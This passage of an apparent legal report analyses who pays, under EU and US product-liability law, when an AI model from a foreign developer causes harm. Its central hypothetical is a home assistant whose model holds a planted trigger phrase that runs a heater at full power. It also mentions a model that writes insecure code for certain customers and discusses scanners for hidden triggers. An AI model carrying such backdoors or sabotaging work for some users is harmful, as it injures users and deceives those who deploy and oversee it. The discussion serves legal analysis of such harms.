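A resident with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can make the company compile its evidence in a form that outsiders can understand. Reed Smith expects a significant change in countries where parties have traditionally had to disclose little evidence. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new duty goes beyond the country's existing rules.

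The duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. The Dutch company can hand over its test results, its command logs and its copy of the model. It does not have the training data or the developer's internal tests, so the court cannot presume a defect from their absence. If the resident also sued the developer, the developer would have its own duty to disclose, but a foreign company willing to ignore a Dutch court's disclosure order might also ignore its judgment.

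The resident may not need the developer's records. If the logs contain the phrase followed by a full-power command, and an expert can reproduce this with the company's copy, the resident has proved the defect without knowing how it arose. Similarly, if an app's missing login control lets an intruder delete someone's family photos, the claimant has to prove the flaw in the app, not the model's tendency to write worse code for certain customers.

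The missing records may hurt the company more than the injured person, since the company has to prove its own defences and may need the records to recover money from the developer. A rented model is harder for everyone to examine because the developer may have replaced it since the accident, leaving only the logs. In that case, a court could reasonably accept that a defect was likely.

### A suspect series

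Some claimants cannot test the item they own. In 2005 the German importer of Boston Scientific's American pacemakers warned doctors that a seal might gradually fail and drain the battery early, according to Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015). It recommended they consider replacing the devices. Two German health insurers then demanded reimbursement for costs related to the implants, according to Counsel's *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH v AOK Sachsen-Anhalt*.

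In a 2015 case about pacemakers and defibrillators, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that if a production series has a potential defect, a court can classify every device in the series as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. The importer was liable for the cost of operations to replace the pacemakers. The Court of Justice left German judges to decide whether turning off a defibrillator's faulty magnetic switch would have been enough, without replacing the device.

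The court's reasoning depended on the vulnerability of heart patients and the devices' "abnormal potential for damage", as quoted in A&L Goodbody's *European Court ruling extends liability of manufacturers for defective medical devices*. The introductory text of the new directive keeps the principle for products with an especially high risk, such as life-sustaining medical devices. An ordinary home assistant probably falls outside that group. Claimants who benefit from the ruling must still prove that the defect caused their damage, according to Michelmores' *What constitutes defective product*.

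Claimants should need this ruling less often with AI models, because unaltered copies of a model have the same weights, whereas a seal may leak in one pacemaker and not in another from the same series. An expert who reproduces the heater behaviour with one copy has strong evidence about all copies that run with the same settings and surrounding software. The ruling might help more with fine-tuned descendants of a faulty model, if a claimant could persuade a court that they belong to one series. A court should be slow to agree, because fine-tuning may have removed the behaviour, and testing the descendant is usually easy.

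Owners who have not been hurt would gain little from the pacemaker ruling. Replacing a pacemaker takes surgery, but owners can unplug an assistant at no expense, and the directive does not compensate them for the defective product itself. They can instead claim a refund or repair if the product is recalled.

### Defects that nobody could have found

The Dutch company will probably argue that nobody could have discovered the phrase. For this development-risk defence, Article 11 requires the company to prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

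The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), about the same defence in the 1985 directive. Under British law, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar goods "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into a test of reasonable care. The Commission lost because the court thought British judges could read the words in line with the directive. But the court ruled that the defence depends on the objective state of knowledge, including the most advanced, and not on what the producer knew or what its industry usually did. The court made one concession to producers, that the knowledge "must have been accessible" when the product went into circulation, as quoted in Hogan Lovells' *Science update the development risks defence how future proof is it*.

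Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, explained accessibility using the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal. He thought it unreasonable to expect a European producer to know of that work. Today, a company that builds its product on a Chinese model and can have papers translated in seconds would find it much harder to rely on his example.

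Suppose one of the developer's employees planted the heater phrase and told nobody. The employee's secret is not accessible knowledge, so it does not by itself defeat the Dutch company's defence. But the company must also show that nobody could have found the phrase by other means. The resident's expert could run Microsoft's scanner for planted triggers, which works without prior knowledge of the phrase, on the company's copy of the model. If the scanner finds the phrase and was available when the company sold the device, the defence should fail, even though a small company could reasonably have decided not to use such a new tool. If the scanner finds nothing, or the model learned the behaviour by accident, the company's defence is stronger.

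Courts have disagreed about dangers that experts know of in general but can't detect in a particular item. In 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for donated blood that carried HIV, because no available test could detect such a recent infection. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court rejected it for blood infected with hepatitis C, because the risk was already known even though nobody could tell which bags were infected. Researchers had publicly shown by 2024 that AI models can contain hidden triggers, so the Dutch company would lose on the English approach but might win on the Amsterdam one. Neither ruling settles how courts must apply the new directive.

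The outcome may depend on how the resident describes the defect. If the defect is the model's response to a rare phrase, perhaps nobody could have discovered it. The resident's better argument is that the assistant was defective because it could run a heater at full power all night with no cut-off. Anyone could have discovered that by reading the design, so the development-risk defence would fail and the resident should usually win.

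The defence can also weaken after the sale, because the directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can update it, and takes account of scientific knowledge during that period. If a reliable scanner appears in 2028 and the company still updates the assistant in 2029, it may be unable to rely on what was known at the time of sale. The wording is not entirely clear, because Article 11 refers to the time of sale "or" the period of control. One passage of the introductory text mentions only the period of control, which favours the resident, but another repeats the "or".

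Taken literally, the objective test could help a developer that planted an undetectable trigger, because the defendant's actual knowledge is irrelevant under it. A court would be very unlikely to accept that reading. Either way, the resident could sue the developer for deliberate wrongdoing under national law.

The defence is not available everywhere, because countries may keep existing exceptions to it or create new ones for specific categories of product if they can justify them in the public interest. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products. Courts normally apply the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was sold there. A company that also sells its assistant in Finland should therefore budget for claims it cannot defeat with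 this defence.

### Free models and claims against the developer

The directive exempts people who develop or supply free and open-source software outside a commercial activity. But most important open-weight models come from companies, and it is unclear whether their free releases are commercial. Putting software on an open repository does not count as supplying it to the market "unless that occurs in the course of a commercial activity". Charging for software makes the supply commercial, and so does asking for users' personal data for most purposes. But the directive also covers products that a business gives away, such as promotional goods. Januschewsky, who runs a small business, would not expect the exemption to cover a free tool that a company offers on its own website.

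A developer would cite the Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024), which treats a free open-source component as supplied to the market only if its original manufacturer monetises it. The liability directive contains no such rule, and even under that test, a developer that sells remote access to the same model might be monetising it. Many open-weight models may not qualify as open-source anyway, because their licences restrict use or because the developer withholds the training code and data. A court would probably treat a large AI company's release as commercial, but would be more likely to exempt a university's model.

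The Dutch company has to pay the resident whether or not the developer is exempt, so the resident may never need to know if it is. The exemption matters to the company because Article 14 lets a company that has compensated a victim seek the money from others that are also liable under Article 8. If the developer is exempt, the Dutch company cannot use that right against the developer.

Even if the developer is liable, the Dutch company may recover nothing. National law governs claims between companies, and permissive software licences usually disclaim all liability. The directive forbids companies from using such disclaimers against injured people but does not generally forbid them between businesses. It expressly upholds a waiver that protects a micro or small software firm, so an integrator should check for one before signing. Few well-known model developers would be small enough to qualify,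 but a start-up selling a fine-tuned version of a model might be.

A Dutch company that wins its claim must then enforce the judgment abroad, the difficulty that importer liability was designed to spare the resident. An importer of finished devices at least has a purchase contract, and perhaps an unpaid invoice from which it can deduct its loss. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for cases where the integrator goes bankrupt before paying the resident, but does not require them to.

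### Who pays in the Dutch case

The table assumes that the new directive applies, that the court finds the assistant defective, and that the development-risk defence fails. The developer can still try to prove that the defect came from the design of the finished product.

| What the Dutch company does | Who in the EU owes the resident compensation | Can the resident also sue the developer? |
|---|---|---|
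| Sells under its own brand with a downloaded model | Dutch company, as manufacturer | Yes, unless the release was non-commercial open-source software |
| Sells under its own brand with a rented model | Dutch company, as manufacturer, and any representative of the developer | Yes |
| Fine-tunes the downloaded model | Dutch company, as manufacturer | Only if the original model already had the defect |
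| Uses a model whose licence excludes the EU | Dutch company, as manufacturer | Probably not, if the developer proves that it did not supply the EU market |
| Imports finished devices under the maker's brand | Dutch company, as importer | Yes |
| Buys those devices from a German wholesaler that imported them | Wholesaler, as importer | Yes |
| Puts its own brand on the wholesaler's devices | Dutch company, as manufacturer, and the wholesaler, as importer | Yes |

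The Dutch company is liable as the manufacturer of the whole assistant, including the model it fine-tuned, so it cannot avoid liability by proving that its changes did not affect the faulty part. That defence would help a company that only fine-tunes models and resells them.

Suppose the burn costs €9,000 in hospital treatment and €2,500 in lost income. The heater also ruins €700 of bedding and a €300 printer that the resident used only for work. The assistant had cost €150. The directive covers €9,000 + €2,500 + €700 = €12,200, but not the printer or the assistant. Dutch law can add compensation for pain and suffering. If a health insurer paid the hospital, the insurer can claim that part from the company, as the German insurers did in the pacemaker case.

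### Losses that need proof of fault

The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for certain losses. These are injuries, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that is not used for work. A laptop that someone uses both at home and for work is therefore covered, but a file used for both purposes is not.

The directive also leaves out purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination, unless they result from damage that it does cover. If the assistant ran the heater all night in an empty room, the family could not use the directive to recover the cost of the electricity. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures somebody, but not if it loses the customer's money.

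These exclusions matter a great deal for the best-documented hidden behaviours. DeepSeek-R1 built a web app for a Uyghur group that let anyone see its users' data. Exposing that data could endanger people, but the directive gives them no claim for a leak alone, because it treats leaked data differently from destroyed data. A company whose insecure code lets criminals into its network has no claim either. It would normally have to rely on its contract with the coding tool's supplier, and such contracts often cap the supplier's liability.

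If a loss falls outside the directive and no suitable contract covers it, the injured party has to claim under national fault law. They usually have to prove that the defendant was careless and that this caused them damage. The rules differ between countries. For example, German courts are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, while Dutch courts have more room to do so. The checks described earlier are irrelevant to strict liability but central to these claims.

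In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, even before a claimant sued, and in some cases presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. For systems that were not high-risk, such as the home assistant, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

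The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the AI Act's duties are mostly owed to regulators, and a fine paid to the state does not compensate the person whose data leaked.

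The withdrawal makes little difference to the burned resident, who has a strict liability claim. It matters more to someone wrongly rejected by an AI recruitment tool, because the product liability directive does not cover that loss. The withdrawn proposal would still have required the claimant to prove fault in most cases. Its disclosure rules applied to high-risk systems, so they would probably not have covered the training records of a foreign developer that had supplied only a model.

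## Who pays in the United States when the foreign maker is out of reach

The EU makes importers liable for harm caused by defective foreign products, but the United States has no such nationwide rule. State law mostly decides who compensates an injured person, and this often depends on whether a court has jurisdiction over the foreign maker and can collect money from it. After builders lined their walls with defective Chinese plasterboard, thousands of homeowners spent up to ten years seeking compensation.

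### Two makers of Chinese drywall

In the mid-2000s, a housing boom and hurricanes left American builders short of drywall, the plasterboard used for interior walls, so suppliers imported it from China. Some of the boards gave off foul-smelling sulphurous gases that corroded wiring and ruined appliances. Some residents complained of nosebleeds and breathing problems. Builders had used the boards in 12,000 to 20,000 homes and businesses, according to the Press Herald.

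Owners sued almost everyone who had handled the drywall, and in June 2009 a judicial panel sent all the federal cases to one judge in New Orleans. Two groups of companies had made most of the boards. *In re Chinese-Manufactured Drywall Products Liability Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2020), which approved the settlement with the second group, describes how differently the two behaved.

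Knauf, a Germany-based group whose Chinese subsidiary had made some of the drywall, appeared in court within three weeks. In 2010 it lost a test case over one family's house and had to pay $164,000, including $137,000 for repairs. In December 2011 it agreed to a settlement that let owners choose between a full repair and a fixed sum. The court puts the total at about $1.1 billion.

Taishan, a Chinese manufacturer, did not answer the first lawsuits. In May 2010 the judge ordered it to pay $2.6 million over seven homes. On the last day to appeal, Taishan appeared in court and argued that the court had no power over it. Thirteen lawyers flew to Hong Kong in 2011 to question its representatives, but disputes over translation made the sessions useless. The judge then travelled there to supervise a second round. In 2014 an appeals court confirmed that the American court could hear the claims. Taishan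 still refused to pay and did not attend a hearing about its assets.

The judge then fined Taishan $40,000 for contempt and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case. Any company that broke the ban would lose a quarter of its profits for that year. Taishan returned to court in February 2015 and paid the 2010 judgment a month later, perhaps because the ban also covered its affiliates. In 2019, it agreed to pay $248 million to settle most of the remaining claims.

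That settlement covered 3,948 known claimants, or about $63,000 each before legal fees. That average is less than half of the repair bill in Knauf's test case, although houses varied in size. The settlement paid nothing for illness, even though claimants gave up the right to sue Taishan over it. The judge approved the sum because many claimants might otherwise have received nothing. Taishan had few or no assets in the United States, and China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing court judgments.

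The judge had also dismissed the claims against CNBM Group, a Chinese state-owned company linked to Taishan, because American law shields foreign governments and their agencies from many lawsuits. A privately owned AI developer could not normally use this protection, even if a state fund held a minority of its shares.

### What the American companies paid

Builders and suppliers had offices, insurance and customers in the United States, so owners could pursue them while Taishan contested jurisdiction. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *In re Chinese-Manufactured Drywall Products Liability Litigation* (2013) lists some of their settlements. Interior Exterior, a large supplier, gave up all $8 million of its primary insurance. Another supplier, Banner, and its insurers paid about $54.5 million. More than 700 other builders, suppliers and installers, with their insurers,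 paid $70.57 million, bringing the total to about $133 million.

Knauf financed the settlements at first and then received credit for money recovered from these companies. Some of the $133 million therefore reduced Knauf's bill instead of adding to what owners received.

The builder Lennar found the drywall in about 400 of its homes and set aside $39.8 million, almost $100,000 per home. It expected to recover $20.7 million from insurance, as Builder's *Lennar Sets Aside $40M for Drywall Repairs* reported.

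These companies could lose money without knowing about the defect. In December 2012 a jury found that Interior Exterior was not a bad-faith seller under Louisiana's law on hidden defects, according to the case timeline in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *MDL*. Two months later, the judge gave final approval to its $8 million settlement.

### When a court can hear the claim

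An American state court can't hear a claim against a foreign company merely because its product hurt someone in that state. In the leading case, summarised in Justia's *J. McIntyre Machinery, Ltd. v. Nicastro* (2011), a British company's metal-cutting machine injured Robert Nicastro in New Jersey. The company sold its machines in the United States and attended trade conventions there, and New Jersey's courts thought this was enough to let him sue in New Jersey.

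The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) disagreed, because Nicastro had not shown that the manufacturer had aimed its conduct at New Jersey. But only four of the nine justices signed the main opinion. Justice Breyer, one of the two others who voted for the result, took a narrower view. According to the National Law Review, he thought a single sale in a state was not enough without "something more", and he was wary of applying one absolute rule to both large manufacturers and small foreign ones.

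Taishan lost the same argument because it had dealt directly with its American buyers. Judge Elrod (2014) wrote the first appeal ruling, in a case about drywall that had reached Virginia homeowners through a local distributor. 600 Camp's *Stream of commerce, from China to Virginia* (2014) explains that Taishan had sold directly into Virginia, adapted the design and markings for its customer there, and planned to expand its sales. Four months later, Judge Higginson (2014) reached the same result in three more drywall cases.

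A developer that rents its model to a company in Chicago is in a similar position to Taishan. It contracts with and bills an Illinois customer, so an Illinois court could probably hear a claim about that model. A developer that posts free weights online has done much less to seek users in Illinois, and it may not know that the Chicago company exists. The resident would need other evidence that the developer courted American users, such as local advertising, technical support or a paid version of the same model.

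Even a favourable ruling on jurisdiction may not produce any money. Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments since 2017, but a claimant cannot count on enforcement. The United States has traditionally had no general treaty with any country on enforcing civil judgments, so the problem extends beyond China. A French developer is easier to sue than a Chinese one mainly if it has offices in the United States or American customers who owe it money.

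### Strict liability and the innocent seller

Under the traditional American rule, an injured person can sue the importer instead of the foreign maker. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many state courts adopt, stated in 1965 that anyone in the business of selling a product is liable for harm from a dangerous defect, even if the seller took all possible care. The rule covers importers, wholesalers and shops as well as manufacturers.

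The California Supreme Court had applied this reasoning to a car dealer a year earlier in *Vandermark v Ford*. It pointed out that the retailer may be the only company in the supply chain that the injured person can reach, and that retailers can press manufacturers to make safer products. The European Commission argued similarly for importer liability in 1976, but the American rule goes further because it covers every commercial seller. A few states, including Michigan and Virginia, never adopted strict liability for defective products, so claimants there must rely on negligence or warranty.

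Many states later decided that it was unfair to make a shop pay for harm caused by a sealed product it could not have checked. Their *innocent-seller* statutes protect sellers that had no part in the defect, but often make them liable if the maker is out of reach.

In Texas, a seller that did not make the product is generally not liable. It loses this protection if it helped design the product, made a change that caused the harm, or knew of the defect, or if the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. If a foreign manufacturer ignores a lawsuit served through the Texas secretary of state, the court presumes that the manufacturer is outside its jurisdiction unless the seller can bring the manufacturer before the court.

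Illinois lets a seller leave the case once the seller has correctly named the manufacturer, but the claimant can bring the seller back if the manufacturer is beyond the court's jurisdiction or unable to pay.

Washington State's statute is the best suited to cases involving foreign makers. A seller takes on the manufacturer's liability if no solvent manufacturer can be served with the lawsuit, or if the claimant very probably could not enforce a judgment against any manufacturer. A seller also takes on this liability if it puts its own brand on the product.

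These differences in the law would have mattered with a company like Taishan, which was solvent and, after years of argument, within the court's jurisdiction. In a state where the law considers only solvency and jurisdiction, a seller could have argued that it was not liable, even though owners could not collect from Taishan. Washington's test is whether the claimant can collect, which is the problem importer liability is supposed to solve.

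### Importers under federal safety law

The federal Consumer Product Safety Act defines a manufacturer as anyone who makes or imports a consumer product. An importer must therefore report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission normally allows a company up to ten working days to investigate first. A company that reports late can face large fines, and the commission can order a recall.

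Companies owe these duties to the regulator. Injured people can sue over some knowing breaches of safety rules, but most courts have refused to let them sue over a failure to report. A company that the commission treats as the "manufacturer" when it demands a recall can therefore still be an innocent seller when an injured customer seeks compensation.

The Act covers *articles* for use in and around the home. A smart speaker or heating controller is clearly an article, and the software inside is part of it. Model weights that a company downloads separately from any device are much harder to fit into the definition, and the Act does not specify who counts as the importer of a downloaded file.

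### Is an AI model a product?

Strict product liability requires a product, and American courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as one. A federal trial court in Florida issued the most important ruling on AI in May 2025, in *Garcia v Character Technologies*. A mother claimed that the design of the company's chatbots had caused her son's death. The company argued that its app was a service.

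The judge let the strict liability claim go ahead. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that the court treated the app as a product because the mother had traced the harm to alleged defects in its design. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes the ruling as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to apply product law to AI software. The judge did not treat the ideas and expressions in the conversations as a product. That limit would hardly affect the home assistant, since an order to run a heater at full power is a function of the device, not an opinion.

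Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as explicitly rejecting the argument that software can never be a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the product question stayed open, and notes that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the judge was assuming that the facts in the complaint were true and deciding only whether the case could continue. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

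Courts in California have disagreed about whether product liability applies to social media. The National Law Review contrasts two decisions from 2023. A state judge dismissed a design claim because Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge declined to classify whole platforms and examined each disputed feature separately. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the court would not extend product liability to social media, so the claimants won on negligence alone.

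More rulings should follow. In February 2026, Judge Murphy ordered California courts to handle a group of suits against OpenAI together, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that in October OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product. The same month, eight state attorneys general sued the company, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

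All these defendants are American companies that built what they sell and have lawyers in court. None of the cases tests what happens when an American firm sells a product built on someone else's model and the model's developer never appears in court.

The argument over whether software is a product matters less for a physical device, because nobody seriously disputes that the company selling the home assistant is selling a product. It matters more to people harmed by a pure software product, and to anyone who wants to sue the model's developer in strict liability. The developer could argue that free model weights are information rather than a product, or that it was not in the business of selling them.

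### Carelessness and malfunctions

If strict liability fails, the injured person can sue the integrator for negligence, provided that it owed them a duty of care. A company that sells heating controls owes one to the people who live with them. The dispute would be about whether the company checked the product adequately before selling it, and the missing cut-off would again be the resident's best evidence.

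The company's relationship with the developer can also affect a negligence claim. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a case about a large data breach at the hotel group Marriott. The judge found that Accenture, which ran Marriott's technology, owed a duty of care to Marriott's customers, partly because it was closely involved in the compromised systems. A developer that hosts and maintains a model for an integrator might owe the integrator's customers a similar duty, but a developer that only published the weights is much less involved. The IAPP adds that a software supplier is less likely to be liable if its client substantially modified the product, so fine-tuning a model may weaken a claim against its developer.

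In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes that courts adopt a *malfunction doctrine* to make negligence easier to prove against AI developers. A claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The jury could find for the claimant but would not have to.

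The idea builds on an existing rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which courts accept some accidents as evidence of negligence in themselves. One version depends on whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, and Ramakrishnan considers it of little use for AI models. Another depends on whether this type of accident ordinarily happens because companies like the defendant were negligent. Product liability has a similar rule that lets a jury infer a defect from an obvious malfunction.

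Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it does something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, such as fraud. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its users or other people. The heater case would meet the second definition, since nobody expects a home assistant to heat a bedroom at full power all night without being asked.

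The main argument for the proposal is that claimants struggle to find experts. Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, and many independent specialists once worked for AI companies or depend on them for access. This problem is less severe with open-weight models, which any expert can download and test.

The proposal would help victims of a foreign model less than its logic suggests. It targets developers, and a developer that does not appear in court will not pay more just because the claim is easier to prove. Ramakrishnan says only that more limited duties might perhaps apply to other companies in the supply chain. If courts extended the doctrine to integrators, they would need to decide whose carelessness probably caused the malfunction. A heater that runs all night suggests that the integrator left out a cut-off, whereas a model that praises a user's delusions points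 more towards carelessness in the developer's training.

It might help some victims of insecure code. An app with no working login control violates an obvious safety expectation, whoever wrote it. But a modest rise in the rate of ordinary coding flaws for certain customers would be much harder to call a clear malfunction. Negligence law also usually denies compensation for purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan wants an exception where a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer, but weak code does not fit that description well.

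Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. It can discourage integrators too, because their test reports could become evidence against them. The malfunction doctrine would reduce this problem a little, since the claim would not depend on the company's records. But a report that predicted the accident would still make the plaintiff's case more persuasive to a jury.

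### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, settling the argument over whether software counts as one. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous.

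In the bill, a "deployer" is anyone who uses or operates an AI system for themselves or others, which is broader than the term's meaning in the EU's AI Act. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. An integrator that left its downloaded model unchanged might claim to be only a deployer. That argument looks weak if the integrator designed the whole assistant around the model, because it would probably count as the assistant's developer.

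Before offering their systems in the United States, foreign developers would have to appoint an agent there to accept legal papers. This is the idea behind the 2013 bill on foreign manufacturers. Claimants would then not have to serve papers abroad, which can take many months. But the agent would not have to pay the judgment, and a developer that uploads weights from another country could fail to appoint one.

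The bill might help claimants more by putting their claims under federal law. In such cases, federal courts may count a foreign defendant's dealings with the whole country if no state's courts could hear the claim. A developer with a few users in each of 50 states could therefore escape under *Nicastro* today but face a federal court under the bill, though the claimant would still have to collect the money.

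The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse if it does not become law by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027. If it lapses, the proposal would need a new sponsor alongside Hawley, because Durbin is retiring from the Senate at that point.

### Bans on Chinese models

Congress has shown more interest in keeping Chinese models out of sensitive work than in compensating people those models harm. The two House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere made 12 recommendations in November 2026. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of them. The committees want an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for establishing where models come from, a bill of materials for AI and systematic evaluations of Chinese models. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract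 work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

The House Committee on Homeland Security groups the recommendations under headings about building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information on threats, punishing the copying of American models and working with allies. None of the headings concerns compensation. Better records of a model's origin could still help an injured person, who might otherwise never learn the developer's name.

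Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices in early 2025. The defence authorisation law for 2026 restricts DeepSeek's AI in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon. The connected-vehicle rule can keep Chinese software out of cars. None of these restrictions covers an ordinary company selling a home assistant to the public.

The US Commerce Department has also put Zhipu, the developer better known as Z.ai, on its Entity List. The listing mainly restricts exports to Zhipu. It does not prohibit American companies from downloading Zhipu's models.

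A ban on using a model does not determine who must compensate the people it harms. A contractor that put a banned model into a Pentagon system could lose its contract even if the model worked well, while a company that sold a lawful American model with the same heater fault would owe the resident money despite breaking no ban. Breaking a ban also would not automatically prove negligence in a later lawsuit. Courts generally treat a broken law as proof of negligence only if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident, and legislators wrote these bans to protect national security and government data, not to prevent household accidents.

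### An American seller of the home assistant

Suppose a Chicago company downloads the model from a foreign developer with no American office and sells the home assistant under its own brand. The heater then burns an Illinois resident.

The company designed and branded the assistant, so it is the manufacturer of the finished product. The Illinois statute on innocent sellers therefore does not protect it, and the resident can claim in strict liability. The company will reply that nobody could have foreseen the phrase. This is a serious argument in many states, where courts often judge a design by the risks that were foreseeable at the time. The resident can again point to the missing cut-off, since a model's occasional mistakes were foreseeable.

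The resident's lawyer might also call the phrase a *manufacturing defect*, meaning a departure from the product's intended design. A manufacturer is liable for such a defect however careful it was, and the claimant need not propose a better design. The label fits a contaminated vial of heparin, but it fits a model less well because every copy has the same weights and behaves in the same way. If a rogue employee planted the phrase, however, the model departs from what the developer and the Chicago company intended. A court could reasonably accept or reject the label.

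A successful claimant can normally recover medical costs, lost wages and compensation for pain. If the company knew about the phrase and kept selling the assistant, a jury might also be able to award punitive damages, which the EU directive does not provide for.

If the Chicago company instead imports finished assistants and keeps the foreign maker's brand, its liability depends heavily on the state. In Illinois, it can name the maker and leave the case, but it may have to return if the maker is out of reach. In Texas, the resident has to prove that one of the exceptions applies. In Washington State, a court could hold the company liable because a judgment against the maker is unlikely to be enforced abroad. A shop that sold the device would face the same tests, and in states without such a statute it could be strictly liable from the start.

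After paying the resident, the Chicago company can try to recover the money from the developer. It then faces the same problems as Taishan's claimants, without thousands of others to share the cost of lawyers. A ban on doing business in the United States eventually worked against Taishan, but a developer that gives its weights away may have no American business to lose. The company is better protected if it checks before launch whether its own insurance covers injuries caused by an AI model.

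## Which company should carry the duty

Courts and legislators have mostly put liability on the importer or integrator because it is the company they can reach. Economists and legal scholars also ask whether a liability rule leads anyone to prevent harm at a reasonable cost. Four of their theories support importer liability for ordinary goods, but all four are weaker for an integrator that can't inspect a model's training or bargain with a developer that gives the model away.

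### Importers as regulators

In *Keeping Imports Safe*, Bamberger and Guzman (2008) distinguish rules about how companies make products from rules about the finished product. American regulators can enforce both at home, but they have little power inside foreign factories, so for imports they depend on penalties for unsafe products. Bamberger and Guzman would impose those penalties on importers and sellers regardless of what they knew, since otherwise they would benefit from not knowing. The penalties would be higher for imports where foreign factories escape process rules that domestic factories must follow.

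They admit they choose importers "mostly by default". But an importer has options a regulator lacks. It can buy the factory, specify the ingredients, demand inspections, test shipments or change suppliers. If the risk is still too expensive, it will stop importing the product, which they count as a success.

They don't aim for zero risk. In their example, a heart drug made in China has a 1 in 3 million chance of being harmful and costs half as much as an American version with a 1 in 5 million chance. If a harmful dose caused $750,000 of harm, the expected harm would be 25 cents per Chinese dose and 15 cents per American one. An importer that paid for all the harm would still choose the Chinese drug if it saved more than 10 cents a dose. By the same reasoning, a free model could be worth using even if it were somewhat riskier than a paid one, provided the integrator paid for the harm.

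Most of the importer's options depend on a contract. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article on companies that police other companies, explains that such firms must write inspection rights into their contracts and punish violations. A company that downloads free model weights has no such contract. Even importers of physical goods may have little leverage, since Chinese manufacturers typically lacked insurance and refused to cover an importer's losses, according to a FindLaw commentary. The integrator can still test the model, decide what it may control, or choose another one.

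### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place accident losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) proposed that courts leave the loss with whichever side was better placed to judge whether a precaution was worth its cost and to act on that judgment. Courts would no longer make that judgment themselves.

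In the Dutch case, the answer depends on how a court describes the hazard. The developer is best placed to prevent a strange response to a phrase, because it controls the training, while the Dutch integrator is best placed to prevent a heater from running all night, because it can add a cut-off. The resident can do little about either. If the developer is beyond the reach of the courts, making it liable won't change how it trains the model and leaves the resident to pay for the harm. The integrator may then be the company that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, among those that would respond to liability.

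In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) divides duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. On these criteria, developers should document and test their models, while integrators should manage the risks of a particular use. By all four, the cut-off is the Dutch company's job. This division works less well for hidden behaviours, because it depends on good documentation from the developer.

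### Gatekeepers who did not build the gate

An accountant can stop a fraud by refusing to approve the accounts. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) used the term *gatekeeper liability* for liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. According to a summary in Huang's University of Chicago dissertation, Kraakman's conditions for a good gatekeeper are that it can stop the misconduct, can do so more cheaply than the state, and already has some incentive to try.

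An integrator can protect its own customers by refusing a model. But a developer that gives the model away loses no sale, and other companies can still download the model. The integrator is no better than a government laboratory at finding a hidden trigger, since both have the same weights. Once somebody has found the trigger, however, the integrator is much better placed to act, because it controls the product and can contact the customers.

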